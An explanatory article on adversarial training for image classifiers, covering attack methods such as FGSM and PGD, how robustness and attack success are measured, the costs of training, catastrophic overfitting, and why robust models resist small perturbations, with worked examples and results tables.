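# Adversarial training: how it makes models resist adversarial examples, what it costs, and why robust models are hard to attack

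## Adversarial examples and how attacks are measured

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail, so that such alterations fool the finished model less often. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Three labelled datasets are common: MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes). On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack, a network trained in the ordinary way labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly, but none once an attacker may shift each colour value by about 3% of its range.

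A CIFAR-10 picture reaches the network as a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of its 1,024 pixels. Call the list x and its correct label y. An adversarial example is a changed list

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

to which the model gives some label other than y. The change δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation limit, the largest size that the rules of the attack allow. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, rely on limits small enough that every permitted x′ should still deserve the label y. Without that condition an attacker could paint a truck over the frog, and the "wrong" answer would be right. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) adds a restriction: only an input that the model classified correctly to begin with can have an adversarial example. Not everybody adopts it, and the choice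 affects how people count an attack's successes.

### Norms and limits

Whether δ counts as small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, so a limit on it lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values by up to that limit at the same time. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it applies to all the changes combined, so the attacker can make small changes across the whole picture or larger ones in a few places.

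Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets an attacker change each value by at most eight steps, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows about 2.3 steps per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or 127 steps if the attacker changes only one value. Croce and colleagues set the limits at 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. These limits are still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, 20 at the ℓ2 limit, and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255.

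These limits are rather crude conventions. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can exceed both limits, although a person would hardly notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient.

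Small changes can still be detectable. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detection algorithms catch nearly all CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack, the field's common test, has altered at 8/255, and argues that this limit allows the attacker unrealistically large changes. This is a good reason not to call such changes invisible, but it is weaker evidence that detection works as a defence, because AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors. In its 2025 survey of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST cites work that bypassed ten detection methods and later work that found detection as hard as building a robust model.

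### Discovery and the linear explanation

People attacked classifiers before deep learning. NIST's history mentions work from 2004 on evading the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to construct inputs that fool classifiers. One of the groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest perturbation δ, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that made the network return that label. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to balance the size of δ against the network's loss on the wrong label. They made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the scale's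 255 steps.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. The researchers suspected that adversarial examples occupy extremely rare pockets that lie close to almost every input, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

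*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a much simpler explanation, which a linear classifier illustrates. This classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b to get a score, w·x + b, and picks one of two classes by whether the score is above or below zero. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To lower the score as much as possible under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker changes every input by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, so δ = −ε · sign(w). The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which equals ε·m·n for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m.

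A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so if the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72. At ε = 8/255, the score drops by 30.72 × 0.0314, or about 0.96, though no colour value moves by more than eight steps. A picture with a score of 0.5, which a logistic model converts to a 62% probability for the first class, now has a score of −0.46 and a probability of 39%. Every picture of the first class whose score was below 0.96 changes its label. Random noise has little effect because the contributions mostly cancel. If each value moves eight steps up or down at random and all weights have the same absolute size, the score typically shifts by only 0.017, about one fifty-fifth as much. As the number of inputs grows, the possible shift grows with it even though ε stays the same, as long as the weights do not shrink to compensate.

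Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to be attacked as if they were, because their designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. They tested this on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable. The attack raised a logistic model's error in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they moved an input steadily further along the attack direction, they found wrong labels over one continuous stretch, not in scattered pockets. A markedly non-linear network, built from radial basis functions that respond only near particular points, still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%.

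The linear account is probably incomplete. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient, even though a linear approximation would predict that such perturbations reduce the model's error. NIST also mentions the explanation that models rely on features of the data that do not match human perception.

### From one gradient step to many

Attacking a network as if it were linear takes one formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

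x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas the attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each of the picture's 3,072 numbers, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly, and one backward pass computes it, as in training. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so a colour value with very little influence moves just as far as the most influential one. This makes sense under an ℓ∞ limit, where changing one value doesn't reduce how far the others can change. FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, but only approximately for a deep network, because the gradient at x describes the loss only very close to x.

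Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step takes the picture outside the allowed region, the projection Π brings it back. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it does this by clipping each value to within ε of the original. For example, suppose the red value is again 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. Four upward steps bring it to 128, a fifth would make it 130, and the projection sets it back to 128. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can go down again. Under an ℓ2 limit, the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer than that. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the region, and with 100,000 such starts around a single picture, they found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured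 that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

Their results for one CIFAR-10 network, trained on adversarial examples, show how much the extra steps matter. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, PGD with seven steps to 50.0%, and PGD with twenty steps to 45.8%. Each attack could change a colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

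Both formulas as written describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, such as the ostrich experiment, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label and takes steps that reduce the loss for that label.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD use the model's gradients, which require its parameters to compute. NIST calls attacks with full knowledge of the system white-box attacks. An attacker without the parameters may still be able to send the model inputs and read its answers. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the input. If the model returns only a label, some methods start from an input it already misclassifies and move along the boundary between two labels towards the original image. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need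 fewer than 1,000 queries.

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target model. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model whose parameters they can access, then applies it to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) strictly requires that the attacker have no access to the target's parameters or gradients and make no queries to it while preparing the attack.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that transfer is the realistic danger, because companies keep their parameters secret and can limit the rate of queries, while the data for training a surrogate is often public. This is true of models behind an interface, but anyone who downloads an openly released model has its parameters. Researchers use white-box attacks mainly to measure a model's worst-case performance, whoever the likely attacker is.

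Real attackers may not work this way. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had made these simply by cropping, masking or blurring images, and such changes need not stay within a small norm limit. A robustness figure therefore means little without its threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

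### Counting successes

Clean accuracy, A, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, R, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation the limit allows. Nobody can check every perturbation of a large network's inputs, and Croce and colleagues note that for ℓp limits, calculating R exactly is NP-hard even with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on R, and a better attack may lower it.

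The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error. Suppose there are N test inputs and the attacker goes after those that the model gets right, which number A·N. Afterwards R·N are still right. The attack has flipped A·N − R·N of them, so

success rate = (A − R) / A = 1 − R/A.

In an example from the RobustBench documentation, a model classifies 46 of 50 pictures correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. The attack makes the model misclassify 19 of those 46, which leaves 27 correct, a robust accuracy of 54%. The attack's success rate is 19/46, or 41.3%, which equals 1 − 54/92. A plain PGD attack in the same example left a robust accuracy of 58%.

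*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, instead defines the success rate as the target model's error rate on the adversarial examples. If the attacker made these from all test inputs, the success rate is 1 − R and includes images that the model would have misclassified without the attack. The two definitions can rank models in opposite orders. The accuracies below are from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

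| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success on correctly classified inputs | Error on all inputs under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked model, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% | 26.3% |
| Model of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% | 56.0% |
| Small network with provable robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| Standard model | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

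An attack success rate measured on correctly classified inputs should be reported with the model's clean accuracy. Attacks have a much lower success rate against the small network than against the model of Mądry and colleagues, but the small network is less accurate both with and without an attack. It misclassifies more than half of the images before any attack, which leaves few correct predictions for an attack to change.

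Success rates for different attacks are also hard to compare. *Back in Black* (2021) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and allows up to three conditions for success: the model misclassifies the perturbed input, the attacker stays within a fixed number of queries, and the perturbation stays within the limit. Published papers differ in which of these conditions they impose. *Back in Black* cites two query attacks on the same type of ImageNet network with reported success rates of 92.2% and 100%, but these rates can be used to rank the attacks only if both had to meet the same conditions.

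The formula 1 − R/A also assumes that every input counted in R was classified correctly before the attack. The definition of robust accuracy guarantees this, because the unchanged picture (δ = 0) is always within the limit. The guarantee doesn't hold when R is measured with a single perturbation carried over from another model, which sometimes corrects the label of a misclassified picture. Counting that picture in R makes the attack look weaker than it was.

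## How adversarial training works, step by step

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and updating its parameters, so the network always learns from perturbations computed against its current parameters.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss over the data small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

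min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner step, the maximisation, attacks a single picture by searching for the δ within the limit that raises its loss most. E averages these worst-case losses over the data. The outer step, the minimisation, searches for the parameters that minimise this average. The statistician Abraham Wald was already working on min-max problems of this kind in the 1940s.

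If the worst-case loss on a picture is low enough, no permitted attack on that picture can succeed. The usual loss for classifiers is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If this loss stays below log 2, about 0.69, for every permitted δ, the correct label always has more than half of the probability. But PGD returns only one perturbation with a high loss, and another may have a higher one, so training uses a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which can't give this guarantee.

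A higher loss also does not always mean a wrong label. If one perturbation gives frog, truck and ship probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%, and another gives them 45%, 55% and 0%, the loss for "frog" is higher in the first case (1.08 against 0.80), but only the second perturbation makes the network choose the wrong label. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to having the attacker and the network compete over a single quantity, and note that this approach has produced limited robustness. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, change the inner step to maximise a lower bound on the classification error. This lets them prove how many iterations training needs, but only for two-layer networks and data that a linear boundary separates. Most work on deep networks still uses the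 original objective.

### One iteration of training

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Give each picture a random starting perturbation within the limit.
3. Run K steps of PGD on each picture, with θ fixed. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, and 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Feed the perturbed pictures to the network with their original labels, and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to θ.
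5. Move θ a small step against this gradient, discard the perturbations, and take the next batch.

The label in step 4 stays the same because the perturbed picture still shows a frog, even if the network now classifies it as something else. In this version of the method, the network trains only on perturbed pictures.

Discarding the perturbations also matters, because each update changes which perturbations work. When the same picture comes up again, step 3 attacks it from a new random start, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starts per batch. They also considered training on perturbations made against other, similar networks, but this doesn't protect against a white-box attacker, who can run PGD on the finished network and reliably find adversarial examples.

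### One step by hand

This example uses a linear classifier with two inputs, weights w = (1, 2), and no constant term. The training point is x = (1.0, 0.1) with label +1, so the score is w·x = 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. The logistic loss for this label is log(1 + exp(−score)), which is about 0.26 here. The attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.2.

Both weights are positive, so lowering both inputs by 0.2 raises the loss the most. This gives x′ = (0.8, −0.1), a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a loss of 0.44.

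For the outer step, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is −s times the input, where s = 1/(1 + exp(score)), so with a step size of 1, training adds s times the input to the weights. Ordinary training uses x, for which s = 0.231, and produces the weights (1 + 0.231, 2 + 0.023). Adversarial training uses x′, for which s = 0.354, and produces (1 + 0.283, 2 − 0.035).

| | Weights | Score at x | Lowest score within the limit |
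|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (1, 2) | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| After an ordinary step | (1.23, 2.02) | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| After an adversarial step | (1.28, 1.96) | 1.48 | 0.83 |

Only the adversarial step lowers the second weight. An attacker who can shift the second input by 0.2 can change it from 0.1 to -0.1, and a positive weight on it then counts against the correct label. The first input stays positive under any permitted attack, and both kinds of training raise its weight.

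One step makes little difference to the worst-case score, and the adversarial step does better partly because it is longer. The difference in direction adds up over many steps. While both weights are positive, the worst-case score is 0.8w₁ − 0.1w₂, so every increase in w₂ reduces robustness. Ordinary training keeps increasing w₂, while adversarial training reduces it towards zero. If a step overshoots and makes w₂ negative, the attacker does best by raising the second input to 0.3, so the next step increases w₂ again.

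The model should change only a little before the attacker responds. If it finished training with the attacker's point fixed at (0.8, −0.1), it would make w₂ strongly negative. The attacker would then switch to (0.8, 0.3), and the model would swing the other way. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that when the two sides alternate best responses like this, they may never settle, even with a linear classifier. This can happen even though the game they study has a stable, robust solution.

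### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 of the algorithm differentiates the loss at x + δ as if δ were a constant. In fact δ depends on θ, because different parameters have different worst perturbations. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 gives conditions under which training can ignore this dependence. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one picture. If the permitted region is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to θ, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

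∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where both gradients are with respect to θ and the one on the right holds δ* fixed. The reason is that δ* is already the best choice, so readjusting it after a tiny change in θ gains the attacker next to nothing. In the worked example it gains nothing at all. As long as both weights are positive, the worst perturbation is (−0.2, −0.2) whatever their exact values, so φ(w) = log(1 + exp(−(0.8w₁ − 0.1w₂))), and its gradient is the one that the adversarial step used.

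Deep networks don't meet these conditions. Many of their units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the loss has kinks where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up so little of the space that training will practically never land on one, which seems reasonable.

A more serious gap is that PGD stops at a local maximum, which need not be δ*. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still holds for a smaller region around that maximum, where it is the highest point. If the perturbation there fools the network, the step at least reduces that error. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem "does not strictly apply" with an approximate maximum, and relies instead on good results in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

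A different problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed that a step against the gradient at any one of them still lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises that loss, no matter how small the learning rate is.

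This can happen even with a single weight. Suppose the input is 0.1 with label +1, ε = 0.2 and w = 0. The score is zero whatever the attacker does, so every permitted perturbation maximises the loss. If the attack returns +0.2, the network trains on 0.3 and increases w. The attacker can then choose −0.2, which changes the input to −0.1 and makes the score negative, so the worst-case loss φ has risen. If the attack had returned −0.2 at the start, training would have made w negative, and φ would also have risen. The published proof shows that φ rises along the gradient and infers that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference holds where φ is smooth, but it fails here because φ has a V-shaped minimum at w = 0 and rises in both directions.

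Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, computes several adversarial examples for the same picture. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method then looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the one-weight example, a quarter of the gradient at 0.3 and three quarters of the gradient at −0.1 cancel, so w correctly stays at zero. On CIFAR-10, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale signals using statistics of the current batch), the method increased robustness faster than PGD training early on. PGD training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and the researchers say current theory can't explain why.

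The theory is stronger for linear classifiers because adversarial training is a convex problem for them, as Liao, Zachariah and Perez-Lebel note in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the parameters. It states that the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss φ, meaning the slope of a line that touches φ from below. Subgradient steps can sometimes raise the loss, but they still converge if the step size shrinks suitably. For deep networks, the justification is mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial training examples fall steadily on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

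### How well PGD finds the worst perturbation

The procedure depends on step 3 finding a perturbation close to the worst one. The loss around a picture has many peaks, but the height PGD reaches seems to depend little on its random start. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times, the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers on any of the pictures they tried. The loss also levelled off after a few steps, and it ended much lower on adversarially trained networks than on standard ones.

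These runs reached different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and their directions from the original picture were nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. PGD can therefore find many different perturbations that are about equally harmful, and it hardly matters for training which one it returns.

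None of this rules out an isolated, much higher peak in the loss that gradient steps almost never reach. But later testing gives some support to the conjecture that other gradient attacks do little better than PGD. The CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy is less than two points lower under AutoAttack than under twenty steps of PGD.

### Why capacity matters

A classifier has to separate the whole permitted regions around the training pictures of different classes. In two dimensions with an ℓ∞ limit, these regions are squares centred on the data points. A straight line that separates the points of two classes may still cut through several squares, and a boundary that avoids every square has to bend more. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust classification to need larger networks.

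On MNIST, the researchers began with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Even small networks classified digits accurately after ordinary training, but when trained against PGD, they gave every digit the same label. As the networks grew, the final loss on adversarial examples fell.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a residual network (a common deep design with shortcuts between layers) with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The table gives their accuracy on the test images at ε = 8.

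| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Simple, on FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide, on FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Simple, on PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, on PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, widening a PGD-trained network raised accuracy by 7.9 points on unaltered pictures but only 2.1 points under attack. They call capacity crucial for robustness, but here the extra capacity mainly recovered clean accuracy that the smaller network had lost. Widening the network without adversarial training did very little against PGD.

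### What training costs, and how to make it cheaper

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a complete step of ordinary training. The parameter update needs one more forward and backward pass, so training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Seven-step training therefore takes roughly eight times as much, and the 40-step MNIST version roughly 41 times.

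Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses each backward pass to compute gradients for both the picture and the parameters, then updates the perturbation and the parameters together. It repeats this m times on the same batch, carrying the perturbation over from one repetition to the next, and then to the next batch. To make up for the repetitions, it goes through the dataset fewer times. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used m = 8 and ten epochs (runs through the training data), which makes 80 passes per picture, whereas ten-step PGD training over 30 epochs needs 330.

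Fast adversarial training, from Wong, Rice and Kolter in 2020, keeps the usual loop but cuts the attack to a single step. It starts from random noise within ±ε, takes one FGSM step of 1.25ε and clips the total perturbation to ±ε. Each batch needs two passes, or 60 per picture over 30 epochs. Another method, YOPO, shortens the passes by approximating most of the attack's gradient computation using only the network's first layer.

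Adversarial training also takes memory, which can be a tighter constraint than computation for large pretrained networks. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, ran one epoch of adversarial training to find the 5% of parameters with the largest gradients, then trained only those. On CIFAR-10, with an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet, this gave higher robust accuracy than training all the parameters, under all four attacks they tried. The method saves memory because the optimiser keeps records for fewer parameters, but it doesn't save computation, since each backward pass still calculates the full gradient.

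### Catastrophic overfitting

In one-step training, robust accuracy against PGD can fall to almost zero within a few epochs, and often within one, while accuracy against FGSM rises sharply. This is called catastrophic overfitting. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had the same symptoms. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples and 90.3% of unaltered pictures, but not a single PGD example. Anyone who tested it only with FGSM would have thought it almost perfectly robust.

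The network can reach this state because FGSM tests so little of the permitted region. Without a random start, it tests only one point per picture, at the full distance ε. Training can lower the loss around that point and leave it high between there and the original picture. Teymourian and colleagues found that a collapsed network trained at 8/255 had high accuracy against FGSM at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255, so a smaller step in the same direction was the stronger attack. They call this epsilon overfitting. Once the loss surface bends like this, FGSM can overshoot the peak and produce a picture with a lower loss than the original, and further training on such examples distorts the surface even more.

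A random start makes collapse less likely but doesn't reliably prevent it. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network, reached 42.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after fast adversarial training, while a larger network, WideResNet-28, ended at zero. For a third network, ResNet-18, they report an average of 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01 over three runs that differed only in random seed. One successful run at about 42.5% and two that collapsed to zero would give those figures.

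### Fixes up to 2026

One group of fixes adds more randomness. N-FGSM, from 2022, doubles the starting noise to ±2ε and skips the clipping. Training perturbations can therefore reach 3ε, and the network can no longer adapt to one exact distance.

Other methods penalise curvature in the loss surface. GradAlign, from 2020, compares the gradient at the original picture with the gradient at a random point nearby and penalises differences in their direction. ELLE, from 2024, picks two random points near the picture and a third on the line between them. It penalises any gap between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the first two. Both methods need extra passes through the network, and forcing the surface to be smooth in directions that no attack would take can reduce clean accuracy.

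SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, adjusts the length of the attack step. Let g be the gradient at the randomly perturbed picture, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after the step. If the loss surface is straight, the gradient doesn't change and the ratio r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁ equals 1, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the surface bends downwards, r is smaller. Treating the loss as a quadratic curve along p puts its peak at a distance proportional to 1/(1 − r), so SORA sets the maximum step to

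α* = 0.02 / (1 − r), but never more than 2ε.

At ε = 8/255, a ratio of 0 gives a maximum step of about 5/255, a ratio of 0.5 gives about 10/255, and any ratio above roughly 0.68 gives the full 16/255. SORA then draws a step size for each colour value at random between zero and α*. It needs no more passes than fast adversarial training, because training already computes g and g′, and SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches.

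The same two gradients can also be used to predict a collapse. Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine of the angle between them, which they call PertAlign. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign started to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy against PGD visibly diverged from accuracy against FGSM. Someone training a network could switch to PGD for a while when PertAlign starts to drop.

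SORA was compared with 11 other one-step methods, three multi-step methods and ordinary training, on six datasets and four main network designs. The perturbation limit was 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and most results are averages of three runs. The table shows some of the results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. "Robust" means accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Backward passes per batch | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST robust |
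|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free (a third of the epochs) | 8 | 77.5% | 42.2% | 70.4% | 31.6% |
| Fast (random start) | 2 | 82.6% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 1.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 79.1% | 44.0% | 74.9% | 1.9% |
| ELLE | 2 | 83.7% | 40.6% | 79.8% | 34.6% |
| SORA | 2 | 79.9% | 43.8% | 84.9% | 35.5% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 83.8% | 42.3% | 83.5% | 40.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 79.4% | 46.2% | 77.6% | 50.7% |

On CIFAR-10 the methods that need little compute perform similarly, but on PathMNIST fast training and N-FGSM collapse, while SORA keeps both its robustness and a high clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.6% robust accuracy compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM, although this comparison rests on a single run.

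The claim that SORA consistently achieves the best results is too strong. SORA uses the same settings for all datasets, which is an advantage in practice, but its designers chose those settings after trying the method on PathMNIST, a medical dataset. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, they did no further tuning, and N-FGSM was slightly more robust on all four network designs, though SORA had higher clean accuracy on each.

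Ten-step PGD training was more robust than SORA wherever the researchers tested both, and they recommend multi-step training to anyone with enough computing power. Even two-step PGD, which takes about one and a half times as much computation as SORA, beat it on PathMNIST by 3 to 9 points of robust accuracy, depending on the network. On CIFAR-10, SORA beat two-step PGD by 1 to 2 points.

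## Why the trained model resists small perturbations

A perturbation fools a classifier when it changes the scores enough to give a wrong label the highest score. Adversarial training makes the scores less sensitive to small changes in the image. It doesn't necessarily make predictions more confident, and a model with less confident predictions can be more robust than one with more confident predictions.

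### Margin and gradient

Let the margin m(x) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The prediction is correct while the margin is positive, so an attack has to push it below zero. Let g be the gradient of the margin at x. If the margin changes almost linearly within the permitted region, a perturbation δ changes it by about g·δ. As with a linear classifier, the worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit then lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. The attack therefore fails if

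m(x) > ε‖g‖₁,

and the smallest perturbation that can succeed has size m(x)/‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 limit, the gradient's ordinary length ‖g‖₂ replaces ‖g‖₁. With more than two labels, the condition has to hold for each wrong label, because one that starts well behind may gain on the correct label faster than the runner-up does.

Suppose ε = 0.031, the usual CIFAR-10 limit. If a model has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 200, an attack can reduce the margin by 0.031 × 200 = 6.2, so it succeeds easily. A perturbation of just over 2/200 = 0.01 would have been enough. A second model has a margin of only 1, but its gradient norm is 20. The attack can reduce this margin by at most 0.62, leaving 0.38. To succeed, it would need a perturbation of just over 1/20 = 0.05, five times as large as for the first model, even though the second model's margin is half the size.

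A large margin alone does not make a model robust. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes both the margin and the gradient ten times as large, but the distance to the decision boundary (where the label changes) stays the same.

Real networks are not exactly linear. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) gives a bound on how much a perturbation can change the loss ℓ:

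|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

Here γ is the largest gap in the permitted region between the actual loss and the linear prediction from the gradient at x. The bound comes from splitting the change in loss into its linear part and the remainder. By the same reasoning, an attack cannot succeed if the margin is larger than ε‖g‖₁ plus the largest gap between the margin and its own linear prediction. The model with 0.38 to spare is safe as long as its margin never falls more than 0.38 below that prediction.

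### Gradients, curvature and distance in real networks

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the input on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They used publicly available models, including two sizes (B and L) of Swin transformer, a type of image network. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

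| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.4% | 0.0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 |
| Swin-B, standard | 84.8% | 0.0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 |
| Swin-L, standard | 86.1% | 0.0% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 |

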